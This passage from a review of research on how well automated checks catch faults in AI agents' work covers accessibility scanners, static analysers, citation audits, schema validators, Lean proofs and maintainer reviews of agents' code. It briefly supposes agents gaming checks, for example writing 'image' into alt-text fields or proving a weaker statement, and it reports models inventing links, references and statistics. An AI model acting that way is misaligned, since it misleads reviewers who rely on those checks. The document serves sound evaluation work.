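The largest of these comparisons is more favourable to the tools. In *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing*, Mishra, Karthik and colleagues (2026) converted expert audits of 11 scholarly platforms into 250 pairs, each with a saved page and one WCAG criterion. The auditors had reported a problem in 78 of the pairs. Axe-core, the rule engine inside axe, flagged 28 of those (36%) and only three of the other 172, a precision of 90%.

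Coverage averaged 36% but varied widely between criteria. Axe-core caught 16 of 17 problems under "name, role, value", which requires that assistive software can identify each control. It caught one of eight problems with image descriptions and none of the ten with keyboard operation. Across all criteria except "name, role, value", it caught 12 of 61 problems, or 20%. Some audits had also relied partly on axe, which favours the tool. Without the problems that the audits credited to axe, coverage across all criteria was 28%.

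Axe-core passed 169 of the 172 pairs where the auditors had reported nothing (98%) and 50 of the 78 where they had reported a problem (64%). A pass therefore multiplies the odds that a page meets the criterion by about 1.5. In this sample, 69% of all pairs met the criterion, compared with 77% of those that axe-core passed. The calculation counts a pair as meeting the criterion if the auditors reported no problem, which is generous, since an audit may not test every criterion on every page.

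Mishra and colleagues also gave each criterion to an AI agent that could operate the page in a browser. The agents found 67 of the 78 problems, including nine of the ten keyboard problems. Their precision was only 56%, because they also flagged 53 pairs where the auditors had reported nothing. The researchers marked 27 of these as possible real faults that the audits had left out. If all 27 were real, precision would be 78%.

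### Faults that appear only in use

The keyboard problems went undetected because a scanner does not use the page. *A11yLTLNav* (Ge, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 56 studies of the difficulties that blind and low-vision people have with websites, and sorted the difficulties by the evidence needed to observe them. Element-level failures are visible in a single part of the page, such as a button without a label. Interaction-level failures lie in what happens after an action, such as when a user opens a dialog box but keyboard focus, the place where the next keypress takes effect, stays on the page behind it. Task-level failures depend on what the user wants to do, such as when a user has to press Tab several hundred times to reach the setting for choosing a store.

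An ordinary scan checks the page in one state, usually as it loads, so it misses a fault that lies in the relation between the page before the dialog opens and the page after. Nothing is wrong before the dialog opens, and its labels and roles may all be correct once it has. Even a recording of both states would not reveal the task-level failure, because each press of the Tab key works as it should, and several hundred presses are too many only for somebody who needs that setting.

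Ge and colleagues' checker, A11yLTLNav, looks for interaction-level failures by pressing keys at random and recording the page's state before and after each press. It compares these records with rules written in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. The rule for the dialog box is:

G(openModal(*d*) → X focusInside(*d*))

Here *d* is the dialog, G means "always" and X means "in the next state". Whenever a dialog opens, focus must be inside it in the next state. Another rule requires focus to return to the button that opened the dialog once the user closes it with Escape. To apply it, the checker must record which button opened the dialog, however many keys it has pressed since.

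A11yLTLNav reported 309 failures on 31 websites that a coding agent had generated as copies of real ones. Two of the researchers confirmed 274 of these failures, a precision of 88.7%. Axe reported 18 failures, 17 of them correctly, and WAVE reported 68, half of them correctly. Both scanned only the first page of each site, whereas A11yLTLNav explored each site for half an hour, which partly explains why it reported more failures. An AI agent that attempted tasks with a screen reader took more than 18 times as long as A11yLTLNav, and 57% of its reports were correct.

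Nobody had listed the faults in these sites beforehand, so the test measures precision but not coverage. The repeat runs give some indication of coverage. Three runs produced 274, 269 and 257 confirmed failures, but together they produced 424 different ones. A single run therefore found at most 65% of what three runs found, and further runs would presumably have added more. A clean result means only that the keys pressed in that half hour did not trigger a violation. The rules also don't refer to the user's goal, so the checker cannot detect many task-level failures.

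### Known bugs in code

Researchers can test static analysers on bugs that software projects have already recorded and fixed. Habib and Pradel (2018), in *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?*, ran three analysers on 594 such bugs in Java programs. Together they found 27, or 4.5%. More recent studies have concentrated on security vulnerabilities, which many analysers target.

Hassler, Görz and Lipp (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools*, tested five static analysers on a benchmark of 112 publicly known bugs put back into newer versions of seven C and C++ programs. The best analyser was CodeQL, which converts code into a database and searches it with queries. At first they counted a bug as found if an analyser reported a similar type of flaw in the right function. By that standard, CodeQL found 31 bugs and the five analysers together found 40.

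Two of the researchers then read all 424 warnings that fell inside the affected functions and judged whether each would have led a code reviewer to the bug. CodeQL's count of detected bugs fell from 31 to 8, and the combined count fell from 40 to 12, or 11% of the bugs, because most of the apparent detections were warnings about something else nearby.

The analysers produced more than 44,000 reports. A gate that allowed no warnings would probably have rejected all seven programs even without the 112 bugs. Fuzzers, which run a program on many generated inputs to detect failures, found 43 of the bugs. Only ten of those were among the 40 that the analysers found according to the automatic count, so the two kinds of check complement each other.

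A gate's owner needs to know which bugs an analyser misses, and also whether it stops reporting a vulnerability once somebody has fixed it. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) tested this on 20,000 snapshots of C and C++ projects, half containing a known vulnerability and half containing the fix. The study counted a snapshot as flagged if the analyser gave at least one relevant warning in the files under examination.

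| Analyser and release | Vulnerable snapshots flagged | Fixed snapshots flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, 2021 | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| CodeQL, 2024 | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| CodeQL, 2026 | 20.7% | 21.3% |
| Infer, 2021 | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Infer, 2024 | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Infer, 2026 | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| Semgrep | 46.5% | 47.9% |

Only the 2024 release of Infer flagged vulnerable code noticeably more often than fixed code. Even then, when it gave no warning, the odds that the vulnerability was absent rose by a factor of only about 1.06. For the other six, a pass gave practically no information about whether the vulnerability was present. CodeQL's coverage almost tripled between 2021 and 2026, but the last column shows that the newer releases gave more warnings on vulnerable and fixed code alike.

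This comparison is somewhat unfair to the analysers, since a fixed file may contain other real faults, and a warning about one of those is not a mistake. But it also inflates their coverage, because any relevant warning in a vulnerable file counts as a detection. Tang and colleagues examined the cases where an analyser's score had dropped most sharply between years, and found that only 6 of 39 CodeQL warnings and 2 of 620 Infer warnings touched a line that the fix had changed. They chose extreme cases, so these proportions do not apply to the whole set, but the result is consistent with Hassler and colleagues' manual check.

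Semgrep did not fully analyse some of the code. It reported success on every run, but 79% of its cases came with notes about code it could not parse or rules that timed out.

Static analysers also miss many faults in code that language models write. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) tested Semgrep and Bandit, a security analyser for Python, on programs that three models had written without seeing any warnings. On SecEvalPlus, a set of tasks with separate security tests, between 62% and 87% of the working programs failed at least one security test. The analysers flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of the insecure programs.

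On another benchmark, RiskyPy, the same two analysers flagged 80% to 94% of the insecure programs. RiskyPy includes only tasks for which Bandit or Semgrep flagged a strong model's solution, so it favours faults that these analysers can detect. The analysers also flagged most of the secure programs. With one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, they flagged 94% of the insecure programs and about 86% of the secure ones. A language model judged which programs were secure, and its verdicts are open to dispute, since two human experts agreed with each other on only 66% of a sample of 50 programs. Even if some verdicts are wrong, an acceptance check with these settings would reject nearly all the programs.

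### Why the published figures disagree

Axe found 29% of the barriers on the GDS page, at most 10.6% of the faults in Equal Entry's shop, 5% of the failures in Roselli's test and 36% of the problems in Mishra and colleagues' sample. The tests used different versions of the tool, but much of the variation comes from what each test counted.

Suppose the transport office from the cycling example expands its report into a small website, which breaks ten WCAG criteria in 50 places. A scan finds every violation of three criteria (18 images without descriptions, nine pieces of faint text and three buttons without names) and no violations of the other seven. Its coverage is 30% by criteria (3 of 10) and 60% by instances (30 of 50). If the only faults that shut anybody out are two that the scan missed, which prevent keyboard users from opening the route map, its coverage of such faults is zero.

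Repetition can raise the figure further. If the site's footer contains one more image without a description, and the footer appears on 100 pages, the scan finds 130 of 150 instances, or 87%. The tool is no better, and one edit to the footer would fix all 100 added instances. Equal Entry allowed each defect to occur only once in its shop, which is partly why its percentages are so low.

Roselli's data show the same effect on a real page. The tool ARC found three of the 37 failures, or 8%. One of the three, a mistake in the code of list items, occurred 28 times. If every occurrence in Roselli's list counts separately, ARC found 31 of 185, or 17%. Weighting failures by harm does not give a single detection rate either, because severity is a judgment. Axe also found the list-item mistake and labelled it "critical", while Roselli rated it "medium".

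Planted faults differ from natural ones because the testers choose how many of each kind to include. Equal Entry planted at least one defect for each applicable criterion, so faults that are rare on real websites counted as much as very common ones. The GDS team mostly used isolated snippets, which make it easy to tell what a tool detected but leave out the surrounding page that a tool might use as evidence.

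Natural faults distort the results differently, because a bug record contains only the bugs somebody noticed. If programmers ran an analyser before release, the bugs it caught would never enter the record, and a later study would underestimate the analyser's value. This may matter little for Hassler and colleagues' benchmark, since the thousands of outstanding warnings suggest the projects were not using such tools.

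Incomplete records also make precision look worse than it is. *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that search for bugs, collected 2,457 known bugs from 20 software projects. It estimated that the total would reach between 5,200 and 5,900 within five years and between 7,200 and 9,400 within ten, based on the rate at which developers had been fixing bugs. A tool that today reported all the bugs in such a total, and nothing else, would have a measured precision of only 26% to 47%, because its reports of bugs not yet on the list would count as false alarms.

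Tool vendors and developers have some freedom to choose the most flattering of these counts. In *Automated WCAG Testing Is Grrreat!*, Roselli responds to a claim of "57% issue coverage" by advising buyers to ask what the vendor means by an issue. Counting instances will often favour the tool, because faults that a program can recognise, such as missing descriptions, tend to repeat across a site. Roselli also quotes an older tally, which counts nine WCAG criteria that no tool can meaningfully test and another 13 for which a person has to verify the results.

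Academic developers can also choose how their tools are tested. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 security analysers, found that nearly all the evaluations used custom benchmarks. Only 11.8% of the analysers were claimed to have detected even one exploitable vulnerability.

Coverage by instances is usually the least useful of these figures for an acceptance gate. An agent can add a hundred missing labels in one pass and still leave a single keyboard fault that stops someone from using the site. The office would learn more from a list of the criteria that the tool can't check, since a reviewer's time would be best spent on those.

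### After the first report

The detection rates above are for work that nobody had yet revised in response to the tool's report, and revision greatly changes what a tool's coverage means. Lunghi and colleagues tested this by giving the models the analysers' warnings and having them revise their code. On RiskyPy, working programs without warnings became significantly more common in all 12 comparisons, but working programs judged secure became significantly more common in only two.

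If a page has five barriers and the tool has an independent 40% chance of detecting each, the chance that it blocks the page on the first scan is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. After the agent repairs what the tool reported, three barriers remain on average, and the tool detects none of them. On the office's expanded website, the second scan would report no faults while 20 of the original 50 remained, including both faults that keep keyboard users from the map.

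That is the outcome if every repair is genuine. An agent could instead clear the 18 missing descriptions by writing "image" in each field, which would replace faults that the tool detects with faults that it cannot detect. The site would then have 38 faults, and the tool would report none of them. The GDS team chose how many unhelpful descriptions to put on its page, but an agent working from the tool's reports can add more.

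## Audits of references, data files and formal proofs that pass their format checks

Agents rarely deliver data files that fail to parse, and most of their references point to something that exists. Their work therefore usually passes validation, and the recipient needs to know how often work that passes is still wrong. Researchers measure this by examining the meaning of correctly formatted output.

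### Links that lead nowhere

The link is the easiest part of a citation to audit. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links in answers from ten commercial systems, including two deep research agents, which search the web in many steps and then write a long report with citations. Between 5% and 18% of each system's links did not open. They looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, to see whether the page had ever existed. When the archive held no copy, they concluded that the system had probably invented the address. Such addresses made up 3% to 13% of each system's links.

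The two deep research agents invented 10.7% of their links on average, compared with 4.8% for the other eight systems. Google's agent invented 13.3% and OpenAI's only 3.5%. Because Google's supplied almost three-quarters of the two agents' links, the average reflects that product more than deep research agents in general. The archive is also incomplete, so some links counted as invented may have led to real pages that were never archived.

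A link checker can remove nearly all of these dead links. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links and let them revise their answers, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Between 10% and 20% of the links remained unclassified, often because a site blocked automated visitors. The tool also doesn't check the page's content, so a working link in a revised answer may lead to a page that has little to do with the claim.

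### Missing references that were never missing

A count of missing references also includes the checker's own mistakes. İlter's re-audit of 50 survey papers began as a correction of such mistakes. The first version, from January 2026, reported that 17.0% of the citations (939 of 5,514) led to no existing work, and treated this as evidence of widespread fabrication. After a reader asked how this figure fitted with the paper's own breakdown of failures, İlter re-examined the checking program. The corrected rate of fabrication was 0.14% (13 of 9,012 references), less than a hundredth of the original figure.

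The old program had extracted the references from PDF files, which often loses the spaces between words. When a DOI ran into the text after it, the program treated the whole string as one identifier, failed to find it and recorded the reference as invented. Of the 154 citations that it classed as broken links, 116 had extra text attached in this way and 33 had lost their endings. Another 208 of the 939 references it had labelled as nonexistent matched no reference in any of the papers, and seem to have been pieces of tables, captions and broken lines.

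The program had also extracted no references from 16 of the 50 papers. Nine of the 13 fabrications were in those papers, so it never checked them, yet it had wrongly flagged hundreds of real works. For the re-audit, İlter took the bibliographies from the papers' source files, which avoids most of these errors.

*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026), an audit of biomedical research agents, had a similar problem. Its first existence check overstated fabrication more than tenfold because it counted a record as missing whenever a database temporarily refused a request. An acceptance gate that made such mistakes would reject sound work, and an agent that then removed every "missing" reference would delete real sources.

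### References built from real parts

Nine of the 13 fabrications in the survey papers were what İlter calls chimeric references. Each part of such an entry is plausible, and some parts come from real publications, but together they describe a work that does not exist. One entry cites a paper on understanding spoken language called ContrastiveMix, by Lin, Chen and Liu. The real ContrastiveMix, by Do, Lee and Hwang, is about searching for information across languages. İlter could not trace the other four fabrications to any publication.

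A chimeric reference can have a correct identifier. One of the surveys cites Self-Refine, a real 2023 paper by Madaan and colleagues, with an invented list of authors and the words "with GPT-4" added to the title. The preprint identifier is one of the few correct details in the entry. A checker that follows it finds the real paper and reports success, because the lookup confirms that the registered work exists without testing whether the entry describes it.

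Comparing titles had missed most of the fabrications, and comparing authors also worked poorly. İlter's program flagged 67 references whose titles matched a real work but whose authors did not, and only two of those were chimeric. For five other chimeric references, the search could not find the real work from the altered title, so there were no authors to compare. The program classed the remaining two as variant titles by the same authors, probably because some of the real authors were still listed. İlter therefore had to read the entries. Nobody else independently checked the verdicts, so there is some uncertainty about individual cases, but this hardly affects the difference between 17% and 0.14%.

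The low average doesn't show that two papers contained 11 of the 13 fabrications. In each of those two, about 2% of the references were fabricated. One confirmed fabrication is a good reason to check the rest of that paper's references by hand.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

Jeong was mainly concerned with content support. Jeong gave three agents, built on the models GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, unresolved biomedical questions and ten tools for searching databases of papers, drugs and clinical trials. The questions had no answer key, so the agents had to find their own sources instead of repeating a ready-made one.

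Jeong's agents produced 4,863 citations, of which about 35 (0.7%) pointed to records that do not exist. Rao and colleagues found much higher rates for web links, and Jeong quotes a still higher rate, 54%, from a study of references in mathematical writing. The agents' rate was probably lower because they mostly copied identifiers from records they had just retrieved. GLM-5.1, the exception, invented about 15% of its identifiers, mainly trial numbers that it supplied from memory.

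A language model then read the title and abstract of each real record and judged whether it supported the claim. It judged that 37.4% of 4,649 citations supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it and 15.9% did not. In one case, an agent reported that a vaccine had remained about 91% effective against COVID-19 but gave the identifier of an eye study that doesn't mention a vaccine. The figure was roughly right and the agent named the correct trial in its text, but a reader who followed the identifier would have found nothing to confirm the claim.

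By these figures, an existence check would have caught about 35 of some 770 bad citations, a coverage of less than 5%. The estimate depends on the judge, GLM-5.1, which was one of the audited models, although it rated its own citations worst. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, put the share of unsupportive citations at 10.6%, which would raise the coverage to between 6% and 7%. When a judge read the full text of 149 sources instead of the abstracts, the share was 16.1%, so the use of abstracts does not seem to explain the result.

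People may be more lenient than either model. In a small spot-check, non-expert reviewers flagged fewer citations than the models did, and their agreement with the models was weak to moderate. Mocan and colleagues' prototype was also stricter than its human annotator. Even when two models agree, both may be applying the same overly strict standard. Jeong calls the 15.9% a provisional estimate until domain experts have reviewed the citations.

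The benchmark's reference answers, which a language model had written, did much worse. Nearly all of their identifiers resolved, but about 74% of roughly 360 sampled citations did not support the claims they were cited for. Jeong therefore did not use these answers as a standard for judging the agents' sources.

### Where the support gets lost

In a deep research system, a claim usually passes through several agents before it reaches the report. A searcher condenses the pages it finds, a researcher writes notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final text. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) checked each agent's output against the material it had received, then traced faulty sentences in the final reports back through the chain.

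They first measured citation recall, the share of sentences needing a citation that have citations supporting them. On 20 research requests, recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. These figures look much worse than Jeong's partly because they count sentences instead of citations, so factual sentences with no citation count as failures. A checker that works through the reference list never examines those sentences. In a separate run of AI-Q on 50 requests, 87.6% of the citations supported their sentences. About 12% did not, which is within Jeong's range.

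In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports arose at the orchestrator. About 31% of all final errors were hallucinations, meaning statements that the agent's input did not support. The rest were citation mistakes, such as dropping a source that the notes had named. The method may overstate the orchestrator's share, because it works back from the final report and stops at the first agent where it finds a mistake. If the orchestrator mishandles a note that was already false, the error is counted as the orchestrator's. When Hirsch and colleagues sampled each agent's output directly, 70.8% of the AI-Q researcher's sentences contained a mistake, compared with 30.9% of the orchestrator's. Short extracts from a single document were wrong only 3.8% of the time.

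TrajectoryKit runs on a smaller model and failed differently. Hallucinations made up 95% of its final errors, and it repeatedly cited real sources for precise statistics it had invented. A link check would not have revealed this because the sources exist, nor would a reader's overall impression, since the reports scored about as well as MS-Agent's on a general measure of quality.

Hirsch and colleagues tried giving AI-Q's orchestrator the original extracts in place of the researcher's notes and, separately, telling it not to use uncited information. Each of these simple changes raised recall from 64.5% to almost 70%. The standard errors were three to four points, so some of the gain could be due to chance. A language model made all of these judgments, and it matched the human labels on 76% of a sample of 50 sentences.

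### Data files with valid structure and wrong values

For data files, researchers can measure form and content separately if they know the right values. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, gave 21 models a text, a question and a JSON schema. The models had to return a file that followed the schema and contained the facts from the text. A validator checked the structure, and the researchers compared every value with a reference file. The results for five of the models show the gap:

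| Model | Files that satisfied the schema | Values that matched exactly | Files correct in every value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.3% | 79.8% | 46.9% |
| Schematron-8B | 98.7% | 73.1% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 76.9% | 39.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.9% | 77.9% | 44.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 96.5% | 80.4% | 50.8% |

The validator rejected fewer than 1% of GPT-5.4's files, although more than half of the files differed from the reference somewhere. Models that complied with the schema more often were not always more accurate. GLM-4.7 satisfied it least often of these five models but had the most correct values.

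Exact matching understates the models' accuracy. A model that wrote "United States" where the reference had "American" scored zero for that value, and a correct list in the wrong order could lose every point. One of the paper's example schemas includes a free-text field for the model's reasoning, where a word-for-word match is very unlikely. GPT-5.4 scored 86.9% on a more lenient measure that gives credit for overlapping words. Singh and colleagues also switched off the models' extended reasoning wherever they could, which probably reduced accuracy somewhat. The comparison includes their company's own model, Interfaze-Beta, which came sixth.

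Accuracy depended heavily on the type of source. The best model for each type got 83.0% of the values right from short texts, 67.2% from scanned documents and 23.7% from recorded meetings. All models worked from written transcripts, so their ability to process images or audio does not explain the decline. The meetings were long, and nearly all of their schemas were complex.

*VAREX* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from documents, found that the kind of error changes as models grow. Very small models often broke the required format. Some returned a copy of the schema instead of the data, and others produced the right structure but left most fields empty. Between about 2 and 4 billion parameters, the main problem shifted to misread, invented or missing values. As models improve, the errors a validator can detect disappear first, and it can't detect most of those that remain.

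Some systems use constrained decoding, which prevents the model from producing text that would violate the schema. If this works perfectly, every file passes, so a pass is no evidence that the values are correct. Constrained decoding is still useful because it makes the files easier for other programs to read. *LLMStructBench* (2026) reports file validity and value accuracy separately for this kind of task, and a gate's records could do the same.

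### What an accepted proof establishes

Formal mathematics has the strongest validators. In Lean, a programming language and proof checker, a user writes definitions, a statement and a proof. A small core program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the definitions and a few basic axioms. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement is true, barring an unlikely bug in the kernel.

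An agent could still prove a different statement from the one requested, or add an axiom that assumes the result. According to Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, a tool called Comparator rules out both. It takes one file with the required statement and another with the agent's solution. If the solution passes, it proves the required statement, uses only permitted axioms and satisfies the kernel. These guarantees assume that the kernel is correct and that the submitted code cannot escape the isolated environment it runs in.

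The remaining question is whether the formal statement expresses what people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, illustrates this with a version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. The Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the definition as well formed.

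People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is weaker than intended, or has conditions that nothing can satisfy, is more dangerous because it may be easy to prove, and the kernel will rightly accept the proof.

### How often formal statements miss the intended meaning

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often this translation goes wrong. They asked an agent built on GPT-5.2 to translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, without proofs. Lean accepted 198 of the translations (87.2%) as well formed. Two language models then compared each translation with the original, and both rated 131 (57.7% of the 227) as faithful. Human reviewers examined the other 67 accepted translations and confirmed errors in 54, so at least 27% of what Lean accepted had the wrong meaning.

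One of these statements said that a non-empty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The translation followed the textbook's wording almost exactly, but the textbook assumed that every matrix in the set has an inverse. Lean's mathematical library assigns the zero matrix as the "inverse" of any matrix that has none, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition but does not contain the identity.

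Lean's error messages helped the agent produce more faithful translations, but they also made a translation that passed Lean's check less likely to be faithful. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 well-formed translations, and the two judges accepted 45 of them (83%) as faithful. With Lean's feedback alone, it produced 203, and the judges accepted 127 (63%).

Other measurements vary widely. A pilot study in *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) found some change of meaning in 19% of formalizations of graduate-level analysis. *Lean-GAP* (2026) reports that an earlier project, FormalMATH, rejected 60.7% of well-formed statements when it checked their meaning. The systems, the difficulty of the mathematics and the strictness of the judges differed.

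The rate also appears to be falling quickly. Zhang and colleagues later tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on the same textbook statements, without tools. Lean accepted about 95% of each model's translations, and GPT-5.2, now the only judge, rejected 54 of those in total. A closer review found real errors in only four of the 54. The true number of errors may be higher, because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted and Opus 5.5 helped review its own work. Both models may also have seen the textbooks, which are public, in training. Even so, most of the rejections were correct for the older agent's work but mistaken for the newer models'. A judge that wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations is useful when 30% of the translations are wrong, but when only 1% are wrong, most of its rejections are false alarms.

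None of these rates applies directly to proved theorems, because the studies examined only statements. A completed proof rules out every mistranslation that is false, including the one about matrices. It does not rule out trivial statements, which were common among the weaker systems' errors and are the easiest to prove. If an agent writes both the statement and the proof, requiring a proof may even increase the share of trivial statements among those accepted.

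### Proofs that cover part of a paper

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large release of results from an internal model, with Lean code for some of them. According to Xena, 290 of the 722 papers came with such code. In around 38 of the 290 (13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, so the Lean check does not establish the conjecture. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results. The misunderstanding arises when someone assumes that Lean has checked a paper because it comes with Lean code.

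A formally proved theorem can settle the main question even if it covers less than the papers it accompanies. In December 2026, OpenAI's model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the same smooth structure. One counterexample is enough to disprove it, and the Lean proof establishes that one exists. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the six accompanying papers make broader claims that the Lean theorem does not cover, including that infinitely many counterexamples exist. The Lean proof also uses a different argument from the lead paper, and mathematicians have only begun to examine the papers' reasoning and broader claims.

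Even when the code states the right theorem, the theorem's meaning depends on the definitions it uses. Axiom, an AI company, used its system to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Xena counts about 5,600 lines of code in the definitions that give the statement its meaning, and had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. The strongest evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeds, since a mistake in one of the listed groups would probably make the theorem false. A mathematician who wants to rely on the result can let the kernel check the proof, but has to read the definitions or trust somebody who has.

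## Human reviews of code that passed its automated tests

Most code has no formal statement that a kernel could check, so an agent's code usually has to pass tests instead. To find out what the tests miss, researchers can ask the people who would have to maintain the code to review it, such as the maintainers of an open-source project, who decide which proposed changes to merge into the official version. Maintainers look at qualities that tests don't cover, but they are less consistent than tests, so a study that relies on their reviews has to measure the reviewers' consistency as well as the agents' performance.

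### A first comparison

In *Research Update* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The agent could not see the grading tests, which came from the people who had originally resolved the issues, and it passed them 38% of the time. METR's researchers then read 15 of the attempts and found none that a maintainer could merge without changes.

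Four of those 15 had passed the tests. One of the four got the core function wrong, three had poor documentation, three had formatting, linting or type problems, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. These problems were about as common among the attempts that had failed the tests, except for the faults in core function. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing change mergeable, about a third of the time the original authors spent on the whole job.

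Four changes are a very small sample, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects. A linter would also report many formatting problems without a human reviewer, so an acceptance check that ran the projects' linters as well as their tests would probably have rejected some of the four changes.

### Maintainers' verdicts on 296 changes

In March 2026 METR published a larger study, for which it recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 changes that AI agents had written for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench issues that human developers had screened for clear descriptions and fair tests. The agents used five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these changes, 265 had passed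 the benchmark's tests, and METR used the other 31, which had failed, to look for false rejects.

The maintainers reviewed each change on GitHub, as they normally would, in a private copy of the project as it stood when the issue was open. They accepted the change or requested revisions, gave their main reason, and estimated its progress towards being mergeable. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier, and did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each change.

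Some of the conditions favoured the agents. METR removed leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers not to object to missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any. The maintainers also worked under unusual conditions. They had no continuous integration, the service that automatically runs a project's tests and linters on every proposed change, so they had to rely on METR's statement that a change had passed an automated grader.

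### Correcting for inconsistent reviewers

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, although the projects had merged all of them. They rated 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to mergeable. Since they rejected about a third of the work their own projects had accepted, some of their rejections of AI work must reflect the same strictness or inconsistency.

METR corrected for this by dividing each model's merge rate by 0.68. Its published averages imply that the tests accepted about 57.6% of all the agents' attempts and that the maintainers would have merged about 22.7%. METR counted attempts that failed the tests as refused.

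- Before the correction, the gap is 57.6 − 22.7 = 34.9 percentage points.
- The corrected merge rate is 22.7 / 0.68 = 33.4%.
- After the correction, the gap is 57.6 − 33.4 = 24.2 points.

The tests' pass rate needs no correction, because every human-written change passed them. On these figures, the tests' escape rate by the maintainers' standard, meaning the share of passing changes the maintainers would have refused, is about 61%, or 42% after the correction. METR rounds the corrected share to "roughly half".

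Dividing by 0.68 assumes that reviewers reject good AI changes as often as good human ones, and that they never accept a bad change. If they accept some bad changes, the true gap is wider than 24 points. It is also wider if a project's standards have risen since it merged the human changes, because some rejections of those changes would be justified, and dividing by 0.68 would favour the agents too much. However, maintainers may have accepted some human changes because they recognised them as already merged. In that case, 68% is too high and the true gap is narrower.

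The 68% is uncertain because it is based on 47 changes. A rough 95% interval runs from 55% to 81%, which would put the corrected gap between 16 and 30 points. METR's published error margins do not include this uncertainty. Even 16 points is a large gap, though. When METR used a more lenient standard, counting every change that a maintainer rated more than 80% of the way to mergeable, the gap was still about 24 points before any correction.

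The corrected gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so it is impossible to tell whether pytest's larger gap reflects a stricter project or a stricter reviewer. METR found no sign that maintainers became harsher as they saw more attempts at the same issue.

METR also asked whether the gap is growing. Test scores rose about 10 points a year faster than corrected merge rates, but the evidence is weak. Among models that led the field at release, the difference shrinks to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12.

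### Reasons for refusal

METR sorted the rejections into three main kinds. Some changes contained bugs or did not resolve the issue. Others resolved it but broke something elsewhere in the project. The rest worked but had poor code quality, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

Review outcomes differed between models, and a pass rate alone would hide most of the differences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes that passed without resolving the issue. Claude Opus 4 was hardly better than 3.7 Sonnet at getting changes merged, but many attempts that would have failed the tests became ones that maintainers rejected only for code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on quality. Maintainers judged GPT-5's code to be noticeably poorer than that of the Anthropic models.

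Anyone would call it a false accept when a change passes the tests but leaves the bug in place. Whether accepting working but poorly written code is also a false accept depends on what the check is needed for. A project that hundreds of people will edit for years has good reason to refuse code that works but is hard to read, while the transport office may not care how its chart script names its variables.

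### Tests that reject correct solutions

Tests can also be too strict. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 changes, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid solution. METR had not chosen these changes at random, and with so few cases the true share of such issues could be close to 20%. Adjusting for the one false rejection barely changed the main result.

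OpenAI has found many more faults of this kind, in benchmarks whose makers had taken care to avoid them. Epoch AI, the research group whose agent runs METR used, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that 93 software developers screened the benchmark of that name, with three checking each task. Epoch AI once estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were still faulty, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI introduced it in August 2024, and in February 2026 told people to stop using it for the strongest models. Ganhotra (2026) summarises the reasons in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. Some tests required an implementation detail that the task never mentioned, such as the name of a helper function in the original solution. Others checked for behaviour that the task description had left out. And because the tasks were public, models could have seen the solutions in training.

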